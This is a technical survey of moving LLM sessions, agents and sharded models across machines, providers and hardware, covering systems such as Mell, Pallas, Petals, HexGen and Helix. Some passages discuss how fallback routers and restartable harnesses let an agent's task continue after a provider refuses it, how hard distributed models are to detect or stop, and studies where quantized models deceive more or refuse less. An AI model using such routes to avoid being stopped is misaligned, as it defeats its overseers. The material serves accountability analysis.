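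The rule considers only time, and with live migration the user notices little of it. But moving a session also affects other users, because copying takes up the network and rebuilding takes up the GPU. *MELL* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) therefore chooses the method separately for each session. The system measures in advance how much data each link can carry within a set time, and how many tokens each instance can rebuild without slowing its other sessions. It then divides the pending moves between the two methods to stay within both limits. Because several instances may share a link, each instance does this calculation for all the pending moves, not just its own.

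Mell also controls which sessions share a GPU. The paper proves that this scheduler never needs more than about four-thirds of the smallest possible number of GPUs, and makes at most ten moves whenever a session starts, ends or grows into a larger size class. It reports that Mell needs 9–31% fewer GPUs than other systems, but at most 15% fewer than load balancing in the style of Llumnix. These savings come from a simulation of a large cluster, based on speeds measured on 12 GPUs, with conversations scaled up tenfold to imitate longer ones. Savings on a real cluster could be quite different, though the proof would still hold.

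### Preparing the move in advance

The two methods can also work on different parts of the same session, which is the idea behind Pallas. A phone user who travels out of range of one base station switches to the next within a moment, while the session's cache is still on the GPU at the old one. Pallas predicts the switch and begins early. The old station sends the tokens up to that point, and the new station rebuilds their cache. Meanwhile the old station goes on answering the user and streams the cache entries for each new token. At the switch, the new station joins the two parts and continues. The length of the pause is

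pause = T + max(0, R − W, L)

where T is the short time needed to activate the session, R is the rebuilding time, W is the head start, and L is the time to send whatever cache is still waiting at the moment of the switch. With enough warning only T remains.

Ding and colleagues report an average pause of 321 ms for Qwen3-32B on a link of only 100 Mb/s. Both halves of the method shorten the pause. With Qwen3-14B at 300 Mb/s, the pause was 235 ms with both. It rose to 655 ms when the new station rebuilt the latest tokens after the switch, and to 12.5 seconds when the old station sent the whole cache, even with the same head start.

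Prediction is the method's weak point. With cells 50 metres wide, the simple predictor picked the wrong station at some point before 37% of the switches, compared with 11% for cells 150 metres wide. The team ran the models on ordinary servers and replayed recorded car journeys, so nobody has yet shown the method working on a real mobile network.

During the preparation, the new station holds most of the session in memory, but only the old one is generating tokens. If the user changes direction, the new station should discard its partial copy. Pallas numbers each attempt so that data from a cancelled one cannot end up in the live session. Deleting a session completely requires deleting these unfinished copies too.

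An operator may also leave the session where it is and forward the tokens from station to station. This delays every token, and the delay grows each time the phone switches stations. The phone's position is then a poor guide to where the model is running.

### What serving software does now

Moving a cache has since become part of normal operation. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens in parallel and makes full use of the GPU's computing power. When it writes the answer, it produces one token at a time and spends much of the time fetching data from memory. If one GPU does both jobs, a long new prompt can delay other users' answers. Operators therefore assign the two jobs to different machines, and the machine that reads the prompt sends its cache to the machine that writes the answer.

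According to AWS's *Disaggregated Inference*, this separation lets the operator add machines for whichever job needs them, keeps new prompts from interrupting answers, and lets each group of machines divide the model among its chips in the way that suits its job. Meta has also adopted the approach. PyTorch reports that Meta's engineers combined it with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, and that this setup produced both the first token and later ones faster than Meta's existing software.

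The open-source project llm-d, which coordinates many vLLM instances, is one example of this hand-over. Red Hat, Google Cloud, IBM Research, CoreWeave and NVIDIA founded it, and it joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in March 2026, according to llm-d. A routing proxy picks a machine for each of the two jobs. According to llm-d, the machine that generates the answer then reads the cache blocks directly from the other machine's GPU memory, without involving that machine's processor. vLLM's *NixlConnector Usage Guide* adds that the transfers are asynchronous, so neither machine has to stop its other work.

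In April 2026, vLLM (2026) extended the hand-over to hybrid models, in which some layers keep a fixed-size state instead of a growing cache. For these models, the software has to deliver both the fixed-size state and the cache before the answer can start.

With this arrangement, at least two machines usually work on each user's answer, even if nothing failed and nobody rebalanced anything. The transfer software counts bytes, transfers and errors, and measures how long each transfer takes. These figures show that caches are moving, but to follow one user's session, an operator would need the proxy's record of which machines it paired.

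Caches can also outlast the answers they were computed for. *llm-d 0.5* (Shaw, Coleman and Costa) describes how instances can reuse stored cache instead of rebuilding it, which saves a lot of work when many requests begin with the same text. As a result, ending a session doesn't necessarily remove its cache from the cluster.

A failure requires the other method, because the cache is lost with the machine. Llumnix drops the sessions on a failed instance, but NVIDIA's Dynamo, a program that coordinates model servers, can recover such sessions. According to NVIDIA's *Request Migration Architecture*, a component in the request path keeps the tokens generated so far. If the worker (the process running the model) fails, this component resends the request to a healthy worker, which continues from the same point. The user notices at most a delay. NVIDIA's *Request Migration* gives the default limit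 as zero migrations, so operators have to switch the function on.

With migration switched on, if somebody kills a worker to stop a session, Dynamo would probably treat this like any other failure and continue the session on another worker. To stop the session, the operator needs to cancel the request itself, which NVIDIA's *Fault Tolerance* lists as a separate mechanism.

### Moving an agent while the model stays where it is

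An agent's task consists of many requests, each containing the conversation so far. The next request may go to a different instance, which can recompute the cache if it doesn't have it. The task therefore doesn't depend on anything kept on the GPUs between requests. The harness, log, files and credentials are enough to continue it on any machine that can reach the model.

An agent is easiest to save between commands. The harness writes the latest result to the log, and the operator copies the files, including any notes the agent keeps as long-term memory. On the new machine, the operator starts the same version of the harness, restores the files, supplies credentials and loads the log. The harness then sends the model the same conversation it would have sent from the old machine. The model receives only text, so it will not detect the move unless something in the text reveals it, such as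 a different folder name or a missing program.

Anthropic's managed agents already work this way, and so do other products. LangGraph, an open-source library for building agents, can save an agent's state to a database after every step, and a new process running the same code can load the last saved state and continue from there. Anthropic also lets users of its coding agent, Claude Code, start a task on a virtual machine in the cloud and later continue it on their own computer. The software fetches the conversation and the agent's branch of the code, while the model keeps running on the provider's servers.

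Moving a task from the cloud to a personal computer can change what the agent is able to do. In the cloud, the agent works in a container with limited access. On the user's computer, the harness may be able to reach private files and saved passwords, depending on the permissions the user grants. The same mistake by the same model could therefore do more damage there.

A command in progress is harder to save. Suppose an agent orders a payment and its machine fails before the harness logs the result. The new harness has no record of the payment and may order it again. Developers can guard against this by giving every payment a unique number, so the bank rejects the duplicate. Programs the agent left running, such as a test server, also stop when the old machine fails, unless the operator has saved the whole container with a tool like CRIU.

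The old harness may also still be running if, for instance, only its network connection failed. Two harnesses would then continue from the same log with the same credentials, so the session would have been copied instead of moved. A lock that lets only one harness write to the log prevents most of the confusion, but it doesn't stop the old harness from using its credentials elsewhere.

Operators, users or recovery software start all these moves, so the products are no evidence that any agent has moved on its own initiative.

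### Continuing on another company's model

Model providers have outages and limit how much each customer can use, so many developers arrange a fallback. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, accepts a list of models in order of preference. If the first one is down, has reached its usage limit or refuses the request under its content rules, OpenRouter sends the conversation to the next, and the reply includes the name of the model that wrote it. LiteLLM, an open-source program that developers can run on their own servers, has a similar feature. The switch can happen between steps of an agent's task, without any person deciding on it.

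The second model receives the conversation as text, splits it into its own tokens, and computes its own cache. Some information may be lost. For example, some providers return a model's reasoning only in encrypted form, which another company's model can't read. The harness may also suit the new model badly if developers built it around the old one's habits, as with the context resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

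The agent has survived the switch under the test used earlier for sessions, because the new instance has enough state to continue the task. It has the same instructions, half-finished work and access to accounts. A customer who receives emails from it would have no reason to think anything had been replaced.

For a safety tester, however, a session that switches to another company's model becomes a different system. The tester examined how one set of weights responds to harmful requests or tempting shortcuts, and those results don't carry over to another company's weights. The second model also reads the first one's messages as its own earlier turns, so it may follow a plan it would not have chosen, or abandon one it would have chosen. A developer can learn how a particular pair of models behaves only by testing switches in the middle of tasks.

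An intermediate case arises when the next entry on the list is the same open-weight model hosted by another company. The behaviour should be close because the weights are the same, although hosts may store them at different precision. Legally and practically, however, the task has moved to a new provider.

It therefore seems best to keep two records for an agent. One covers the task, with its log and credentials, so that an operator knows what has to end when somebody orders a stop. The other lists which model wrote each step, so that an investigator can find which model's weights produced a given action. If a router can swap the model, a single name for the agent can't identify both the task and the model behind each step.

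Fallback also makes it harder for a model provider to stop an agent by refusing its calls. A router may treat the refusal like an outage and try the next model on its list, so the task continues on a competitor's model. Other parties can also try to stop the agent, but each faces a similar limitation.

| Who | How they can stop the task | When it continues anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Refuses the agent's requests | The harness or router has another provider to try |
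| Routing service | Closes the customer's account | The harness can also call a provider directly |
| Operator of the harness's machine | Ends the harness | A person or an orchestrator starts a new one from the log |
| Keeper of the log and files | Locks or deletes them | Somebody has another copy |

Services that the agent uses can also revoke its credentials, which shuts it out of those services whichever model it runs on.

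How many of these parties have to cooperate depends on the product. With a managed agent, one company may run the model, the harness and the log, and it can stop the task on its own. A developer who combines an open-source harness, a rented machine and a routing service splits these functions among several companies, but can still end the task quickly by stopping the harness and preventing restarts. An outsider who knows only the name of the model would have to start with its provider, whose records may contain only the steps its own model wrote.

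## Spreading one model over several machines and moving part of it

Many models are too large for one GPU, so operators divide them among several. *Helix* (Mei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many GPUs a model needs if half of the memory holds weights and half holds the KV cache. LLaMA-2-70B needs four H100s, or twelve of the much cheaper L4s. LLaMA-3-405B needs 21 H100s or 68 L4s. A server rarely has more than eight GPUs, so the larger model has to run on several hosts. Each host then holds a shard, a part of the model that can't produce text without the others.

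An operator can also move a single shard, which is a form of partial migration. A sharded system's location is a list of hosts that can change one entry at a time.

### Three ways to divide a model

The simplest way to divide a model is by layers, which engineers call pipeline parallelism. A model passes every token through its layers in a fixed order. If one host holds layers 1 to 4 and another holds layers 5 to 8, the first computes its layers and sends the result to the second. The result for one token is a list of numbers whose length equals the model's width. At a width of 5,120 and 2 bytes per number, each hop between hosts carries about 10 KB per token. The amount per token stays the same however long the session is, because each host keeps the KV cache for its own layers.

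Operators can also divide the layers themselves, which is called tensor parallelism. A layer mostly multiplies the token's numbers by large tables of weights. Each GPU holds a slice of every table and computes a partial result, and the GPUs have to add up their partial results before the next step can begin. *HexGen* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) explains that this addition, called an AllReduce, happens twice in every layer. The paper models each AllReduce as two exchanges. Every GPU first collects and sums one share of the result, then sends the finished share to the others. A model with 40 layers therefore needs 160 exchanges for each token, one after another.

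Division by experts works only for mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If the experts are on different hosts, the token's numbers must go to the hosts with the chosen experts, and the results must come back. In a 40-layer model this can mean 80 trips per token, one out and one back for each layer.

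The table compares the three for a model with 40 layers and a width of 5,120. The 50 ms delay per trip is the average that Mei and colleagues assume between distant regions.

| Division | Trips per token, one after another | Data per token, all hosts together | Delay per token at 50 ms a trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By layers, ten hosts | 10 | 0.1 MB | 0.5 s |
| Within layers, four hosts | 160 | 4.9 MB | 8 s |
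| By experts, eight chosen per layer | 80 | up to 6.6 MB | 4 s |

Inside a server, a trip takes a few microseconds, so 160 of them add only about a millisecond. Over the internet, the same 160 trips would make the model too slow for conversation. Mei and colleagues, like Jiang and colleagues, therefore split individual layers only among the GPUs of one machine, and place different whole layers on different machines.

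How a model is divided also affects how easily a part can move. Experts store nothing about earlier tokens, so moving one only requires copying its weights and routing tokens to its new location. A machine that holds whole layers also holds their cache, so there is more to move. When each layer is split across GPUs, each GPU holds part of the cache for every layer and all the GPUs work in step, so replacing one interrupts the whole group.

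### How distance slows a layered model

Suppose ten hosts each hold a tenth of the layers and need 10 ms to compute them for each token. If the network delay is negligible, a token takes 10 × 10 = 100 ms, and the model generates 10 tokens a second. If every hop adds 50 ms, a token takes 10 × (10 + 50) = 600 ms, and the model generates about 1.7 tokens a second. A 1,000-token answer then takes ten minutes. No host can start on the next token until the current one is finished, because each token depends on the one before it.

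Bandwidth hardly matters when the model is generating text one token at a time. A home connection with an upload speed of 20 Mb/s sends the 10 KB for each token in 4 ms, much less than the network delay. Bandwidth does matter when the model reads a long prompt, because the numbers for all the prompt's tokens have to cross each hop. For 4,000 tokens that is 41 MB, which takes 16 seconds on the same connection.

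A model divided over several machines is hard to notice on a network because the machines exchange little data. At 1.7 tokens a second, each hop between machines carries about 0.14 Mb/s, far less than a video call. As with a moving session, only a transfer of weights would stand out, and each host downloads its share only once.

In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how distance affects LLaMA-30B. They put 20 layers on each of three RTX 5090 GPUs and ran 32 sessions at once. Each stage sent 416 KB per step, which matches the formula for 32 tokens at this model's width of 6,656. Communication between the GPUs took 10 ms of each step in a data centre, and 58 ms, or 57% of the total time, when the GPUs were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

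Distance reduces total output much less than it slows a single session. In the example with ten hosts, each GPU works for 10 ms and then waits 590 ms for the same session's next token, but it can serve other sessions during the wait. With 60 sessions in progress, the hosts would be fully busy and together produce 100 tokens a second, though each user would still get only 1.7. Chen and colleagues therefore aim their system at work such as processing large collections of documents, where nobody is waiting for the next word.

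### Moving one shard to another host

Take Llama-3-70B on eight hosts with ten layers each. One shard has 17.5 GB of weights, and its part of the cache for a session of 4,000 tokens takes up 164 MB. The operator can replace one of the hosts as follows:

1. The scheduler chooses a new host with enough free memory and good links to the hosts before and after it in the chain.
2. The new host loads the shard's weights. Downloading them at 100 Mb/s takes 23 minutes, but the old host can keep working during that time.
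3. The new host gets the cache for its ten layers. The old host can send it, which takes 13 seconds at the same speed, or the new host can rebuild it.
4. The preceding host starts sending its results to the new host instead of the old one.
5. The old host deletes its part of the session and frees the memory.

In this case, the token list alone is not enough to rebuild the cache. Layers 31 to 40, for example, work on the output of layer 30, so their host needs that output for every earlier token. Unless somebody has stored it, the hosts with layers 1 to 30 have to process the whole text again. The stored output for 4,000 tokens is 66 MB, less than half the size of the cache.

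If the old host has failed, the session can't continue until the new host has both the weights and the cache. Switching to a host that has already loaded the same layers avoids most of the 23-minute wait. A system that must survive failures therefore keeps several copies of each shard.

### Petals

Petals is a program that lets volunteers run a large open-weight model together over the internet. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Each volunteer's computer, called a server, holds some consecutive layers of the model. The user's computer, called the client, holds only the tables that turn tokens into numbers and the final numbers back into tokens. For BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights, these tables are less than 3% of the model.

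The client measures the delay to each server and picks the fastest chain of servers that covers all the model's layers. Each server sends its results to both the next server and the client, which stores them. If a server disappears, the client looks for another server with the same layers, or several that together cover them. The client then sends the replacement everything it had sent to the lost server, so that the replacement can rebuild its cache and the session can continue. The other servers keep their caches and don't repeat any work.

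Borzunov and colleagues measured how fast one user gets tokens:

| Model and hardware | Network | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B, three T4 GPUs | 1 Gb/s, round trip under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| Llama 2 70B, three T4 GPUs | 100 Mb/s, round trip under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| Llama 2 70B, three T4 GPUs | 100 Mb/s, round trip 100 ms | 1.57 |
| BLOOM, three A100 GPUs in one server | direct links between the GPUs | 2.46 |
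| BLOOM, three A100 GPUs | 100 Mb/s, round trip 100 ms | 1.23 |
| BLOOM, 14 small servers in Europe and North America | internet, 100–1,000 Mb/s | 0.83 |

Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth made no difference to Llama 2, but the longer delay added 0.2 seconds per token. This equals four one-way trips of 50 ms, with one from the client to the first server, two between servers, and one back to the client. Longer chains added more delay than the number of trips accounts for. With BLOOM on 12 simulated servers, the longer delay added 0.95 seconds per token, although 13 trips should take 0.65 seconds.

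These speeds are low, but the alternative for somebody with one small GPU was to keep the weights in main memory and load them onto the GPU layer by layer for every token. With this method, Llama 2 produced 0.14 tokens a second and BLOOM about 0.05.

The researchers tested failures separately, on a smaller BLOOM model with 7.1 billion weights split into four stages. They made a fixed share of the transmissions between stages fail and compared Petals with two simpler methods. One starts the text over after a failure, and the other keeps no cache, so it reprocesses all earlier tokens at every step. The figures are tokens per second for a text of 1,024 tokens.

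| Share of transmissions that fail | Restarting | No cache | Petals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.5 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 0.01% | 11.8 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.48 | 0.89 | 7.76 |
| 1% | did not finish within an hour | 0.89 | 2.17 |

Such a text takes 4,096 transmissions, so about 41 of them fail at a failure rate of 1%. Petals still finished when it lost its server state at that rate, but it ran at a fifth of its normal speed. All four GPUs were in one computer, so the test did not include the time needed to send the stored results over a slow connection.

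Petals has no central scheduler. Servers list in a shared directory which layers they hold and how fast they are. A new server picks the layers with the least capacity, and every server periodically checks whether it should switch to others. It switches only if it estimates that total speed would rise by at least 20%, because switching discards the caches for its old layers and clients then have to rebuild them on other servers, as they do after a failure. In a simulation with 206 servers that came and went during the day, this method kept the speed mostly within 10–15% of the best possible. When servers picked their layers at random and never switched, some layers were usually missing and the model could not run.

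In Petals, the software on volunteers' and users' computers starts the moves, and no single person has to approve or record them. Over a long session, every server in the chain may change while the model continues the same text.

Few people seem to be maintaining Petals. Its latest release dates from September 2023, according to RepositoryStats' *bigscience-workshop / petals*. Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data on open-source software, counted no changes to the code in the year before its last update. The public network may still be running, since volunteers can keep using the old version, and the project's description still lists Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. Researchers still use Petals as the standard comparison for newer systems.

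### Placing shards on unequal machines

Equal shards work badly when the machines differ. Jiang and colleagues give the example of running LLaMA-2-70B on one server with four 48 GB GPUs, one with two 24 GB GPUs and one with two 16 GB GPUs. An eighth of the weights is 17.5 GB, which doesn't fit on the smallest GPUs. Their system, HexGen, puts 48 layers on the largest server, 20 on the next and 12 on the smallest, and splits each layer across the GPUs in its server. This was twice as fast as a simpler layout that chained eight single GPUs, and 19 times as fast as another that split individual layers across two servers.

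To find a layout, HexGen starts with a rough grouping of the GPUs. It then tries merging groups, splitting them or swapping GPUs between them, and keeps the changes that should let more requests finish on time. For each group, it calculates the best order and division from the speed and memory of the GPUs and the delay and bandwidth of the links.

The HexGen team rented assorted GPUs in Iceland, Norway, Nevada and Illinois for about $65 an hour, and compared them with 16 A100s in one data centre for the same price. HexGen handled twice as many requests on average, and up to four times as many, when the data centre ran the team's own basic software. When the A100s ran Hugging Face's serving program instead, HexGen handled about the same number of requests and was at most 1.25 times as fast. These results show that scattered GPUs could match a data centre at 2023 prices, but not that they clearly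 beat it.

HexGen can also adapt when machines leave. After four GPUs went offline, it found a new layout in under 30 seconds and lost little performance. Any host that receives new layers still has to load their weights. HexGen handled up to ten times as many requests as Petals with less than half the budget. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to planning the whole layout in advance.

Helix, the system by Mei and colleagues, treats placing the layers on machines as a maximum-flow problem, like finding how much water a network of pipes can carry. Each machine has a capacity in tokens per second, which depends on how many layers it holds. A link's capacity is its bandwidth divided by the data sent per token. For example, a 100 Mb/s link between two machines running parts of LLaMA-2-70B, which exchange 16 KB per token, can carry about 760 tokens per second. The links at either end of the chain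 carry only the tokens themselves, at 4 bytes each, so they almost never fill up. For any placement, the maximum flow is the most tokens per second the cluster can produce. An optimisation program searches for the placement with the highest maximum flow.

Each request then gets its own route through the machines. Two sessions on the same model may share only some of their machines, so an operator who wants to know where one session runs has to query the coordinator, the machine that assigns the routes.

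The table shows the ratio of Helix's token output to that of each of two alternatives, with requests arriving at realistic times. One alternative builds a separate chain from each type of GPU. The other is the team's adaptation of Swarm, a system for training models on unreliable machines.

| Cluster | Against separate chains | Against Swarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 machines in one region, LLaMA-2-70B | 1.69 | 2.00 |
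| The same machines in three regions, LLaMA-2-70B (simulated) | 1.79 | 1.97 |
| 42 machine nodes of seven types (simulated) | 3.29 | 1.48 |

Only the first row comes from real machines, although the simulator was within 5% of the real results where the team could check it. The paper's headline figure of 3.3 is the 3.29 rounded up, and it overstates Helix's advantage, because three of the seven machine types can't hold the model alone and stood idle in the baseline. When the team combined them into one more chain, the advantage fell to 2.54. Finding a good placement can take hours for a large cluster, so Helix suits a fixed set of machines better than volunteer machines that come and go.

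For the smaller LLaMA-30B, Helix found that the best plan was three complete copies, each on one type of GPU. This plan beat separate chains by only 4–14%. HexGen also avoided links between regions. An operator with enough hardware in one place will therefore usually keep each copy there. A single copy spread across countries suggests that the operator had no better hardware or had another reason to spread it.

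### Mixed and volunteer hardware since 2025

Newer systems combine this planning with the methods for moving sessions. *HexGen-2* (2025) separates prompt reading from answer writing on clusters of mixed GPUs. *Parallax* (2025) plans in two phases how to serve a model on volunteers' GPUs connected by slow links.

BloomBee, the system by Chen and colleagues, is designed mainly to reduce the slowdown caused by distance between hosts. It moves part of the KV cache to main memory so that each GPU has room for more layers, which shortens the chain. It leaves out hosts whose connections would slow the chain down, and it compresses the numbers without loss before sending them. It uses speculative decoding, in which a small model on the user's computer predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. If each pass produces three tokens, the ten distant hosts in the example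 would produce about 5 tokens a second instead of 1.7. Wrong predictions take up bandwidth, so BloomBee discards unlikely ones before sending them.

Chen and colleagues report that BloomBee achieves up to 1.76 times the output of Helix and Petals, with up to 43% less delay. It plans how to assign a model's 80 layers to eight hosts in under a millisecond, so planning would not hold up a replacement, although loading the weights still would.

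Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) work on serving models from public supercomputers, which some governments want to use so they can control their own AI services. These machines usually lack an orchestrator, and a scheduler gives each job some nodes for a limited time. A permanent service would have to keep starting on new nodes, so its location would change even if nothing failed.

Volunteer networks may also stop dividing models. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a paid network in which each home GPU runs a whole model that fits on it. Open-weight models of that size can now do many practical tasks, so the network doesn't need to link machines over slow connections. By the paper's figures, an owner whose card serves one request at a time earns 5.6 cents per million tokens and pays 7.8 cents for the electricity, so the card is profitable only when it handles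 many requests at once.

### What the owner of one host can see

The owner of a host knows which model it serves, because the host has to load weights from that model. The owner can also see how many tokens pass through, when they arrive, and which network addresses they come from. An address may belong to a relay, as it did for four of the 14 servers in the intercontinental Petals test.

How much of the text the owner can read depends on which layers the host holds. Borzunov and colleagues warn that servers with the first layers may be able to recover the user's data. The client turns each token into numbers with a fixed table, which anyone can download for an open-weight model. The owner of a server with the first layers can then find each token by comparing the incoming numbers with the table.

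The numbers that reach later layers mix information from all the earlier tokens, so the owner of a middle host can't use a simple table to turn them back into text. But the owner can also download the missing layers. Because the numbers for one token depend only on that token and those before it, an owner who knows the text so far could run every possible next token through the earlier layers and pick the one that fits best. BLOOM has about 250,000 possible tokens, so this would take a lot of computation unless the owner tried likely words first. Borzunov and colleagues did not test such an attack, and compression and small numerical differences between GPUs would make the match less exact. Still, users shouldn't assume that a middle host can't read their text. If the developer has kept the weights secret, the owner of one shard lacks the layers needed for this attack.

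The owner of the last host can similarly use the published table and that host's output to compute which token probably comes next.

In the network Lin and Zhang propose, an ordinary home GPU runs the whole model, so its owner can read every prompt it receives. The network therefore sends jobs to outside machines only if the customer has agreed. Petals' developers recommend that people with sensitive data use only servers they trust, or set up a private network.

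An owner can also change what the model writes by returning false numbers. Borzunov and colleagues suggest sending servers disguised test requests, or running the same text through two separate chains and comparing the results. Lin and Zhang propose recomputing randomly chosen jobs and withholding a cheating owner's unpaid earnings. These checks can expose an owner who returns false numbers, but they don't protect against one who only reads the data.

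An investigator who seizes one host finds only a few of the model's layers on its disk. The investigator can match these layers to a published model but can't use them to generate text. While the power stays on, the host's memory may also hold part of a session's cache. Switching off the host interrupts the session only until another host with the same layers takes over.

The investigator can find the other hosts by following the seized machine's connections to the hosts before and after it in the chain. In a public Petals network, the shared directory lists the servers for every layer, and anyone who joins can read it. A private network doesn't open its directory to outsiders, so the investigator would need a member's cooperation or data from the seized machine.

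## What changes when the new hardware is of a different kind

Operators often have to run the same model on very different hardware. Anthropic serves its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). Someone who downloads an open-weight model may have only a laptop. A single instance can also run on mixed hardware, as in the systems that place shards on unequal GPUs.

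Some of a running system's state can't be transferred to a different type of chip. The model may also behave differently on the new chip, which matters if people judged it safe on the old hardware.

### What can move between chip types

| Part | Can it move to another type of chip? |
| --- | --- |
| Token list | Yes, unchanged |
| Weights | Yes, though the new host may have to rearrange or round them |
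| KV cache | Only if the format and layout match, or if software converts it |
| Compiled code | Generally not, so the new host compiles its own |
| GPU checkpoint | Generally not |

A compiler translates the model's operations into instructions for one kind of chip, and other kinds can't execute them. A GPU checkpoint contains these instructions, which is one reason CRIUgpu needs the same type of GPU on both machines.

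The new host may arrange the numbers in the KV cache differently, for example by grouping tokens into blocks of another size or dividing the attention heads among more GPUs. Software can rearrange the numbers to match without losing any information. If the new host uses fewer bytes per number, however, the conversion also rounds them. The 3.2 GB cache of a 4,000-token session on LLaMA-2-13B would shrink to 1.6 GB at one byte per number, and converting it back later would not restore the lost digits.

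Rebuilding the cache from the tokens, as Fu and colleagues do, avoids the conversion, so it should also work between chip types as long as the new host has the weights loaded and the code compiled.

### Why the same weights can give a different answer

A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of every addition. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

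(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010

Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results.

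A language model adds up thousands of products to get each number in a layer. The chip divides this work among its cores and then combines the partial sums. Another type of chip may divide the work differently, so the same weights and tokens may give slightly different results.

Rounding differences between the old and new hardware usually have no visible effect. But suppose two candidates for the next token have probabilities of 30.01% and 30.00%. A tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and software that always picks the most probable token will then pick a different one. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer can change too.

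A model's output can vary even when nobody moves the system. Thinking Machines sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times. The software always picked the most probable token, yet it produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

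Thinking Machines found that the answers varied because of how servers batch requests. Many engineers had blamed GPU cores for finishing in an unpredictable order. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software divides the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. The company wrote kernels that add in the same order for every batch size, and with these all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the new ones, or 42 seconds after the engineers improved the attention step.

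This remedy does not cover a move between chip types, because a different GPU or software version may still give different numbers. Even between identical GPUs, a session can continue differently if the new host rebuilds the cache. Ordinary software may group the sums differently when it processes 1,000 tokens at once than when it generates them one at a time. A changed answer is therefore poor evidence that somebody has changed the model, and this also makes it harder to check a host by recomputing its work.

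Rounding differences of this size probably don't change how often a model refuses harmful requests. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, ran two small models in two different programs each, without reducing the precision of the weights. Between programs, the share of harmful requests the model complied with differed by 2.5 percentage points for one model and 0.8 for the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is only indirect evidence about changing chips, because the experiment compared programs.

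### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Moving a model to smaller hardware often requires quantization, storing each weight in fewer bits. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. If the weights in a group range from −0.30 to 0.45, the 16 values are 0.05 apart. A weight of 0.117 becomes 0.10, an error of 0.017.

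In the common format that Kaya tested, 64 weights share a scale and an offset, which adds half a bit per weight. A model with 70 billion weights then takes about 39 GB instead of 140 GB, so it fits on one 48 GB GPU instead of needing two 80 GB GPUs.

The new hardware may also have fewer safeguards. *MOMAT* (2026) points out that quantized models on small devices typically run without the extra safety models and server-side monitoring that a company can use in a data centre.

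How much the model itself changes depends on what researchers measure. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, at three levels of precision. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Test | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU), correct | 71.6 | 71.9 | 67.3 |
| Science questions (ARC), correct | 49.7 | 49.0 | 44.7 |
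| Explicit instructions, followed | 83.3 | 80.3 | 82.3 |
| Ordinary users' requests, fulfilled | 66.0 | 62.7 | 57.7 |
| Requests to deceive, complied with | 42.7 | 47.0 | 53.7 |
| Harmful or inappropriate requests, fulfilled | 14.7 | 13.3 | 19.0 |

At 4 bits, the model still followed clear instructions but deceived more often. With about 300 questions per test, the 11-point rise in deception is probably real, while the 4-point rise in the last row could be chance. AWQ, a more careful 4-bit method that uses sample text to choose the rounding, gave 11.0% in the last row, lower than the original.

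The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did much worse. At 4 bits, its score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled, according to the AI judge, rose from 57% to 78%. However, 42% of its replies to those requests were largely repetition, up from 3%, so some of the apparent compliance may be useless babble that contains no refusal.

A collapse like this is easy to notice. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for cases that are harder to catch, where the answers stay good but the model refuses less often. The paper covers 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, the quality score rose or fell by at most 2 points, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of these nine were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ, another 4-bit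 method. The most extreme was Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ, whose quality score rose by 8 points while refusals fell by 68. When an AI judge decided what counted as a refusal, the changes were smaller, but the largest was still 57 points. At 8 bits, no model changed by more than 2.6 points on the judge's count.

Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and found that quantization can make a model refuse more or less often. The 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 35% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 45% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more likely to refuse that style of request without getting better at recognising harm. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B went on to give harmful content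 in 24% of cases, compared with 18% for the original. When people labelled the answers, the rise was 19 percentage points instead of 6, though with a wide margin of error. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

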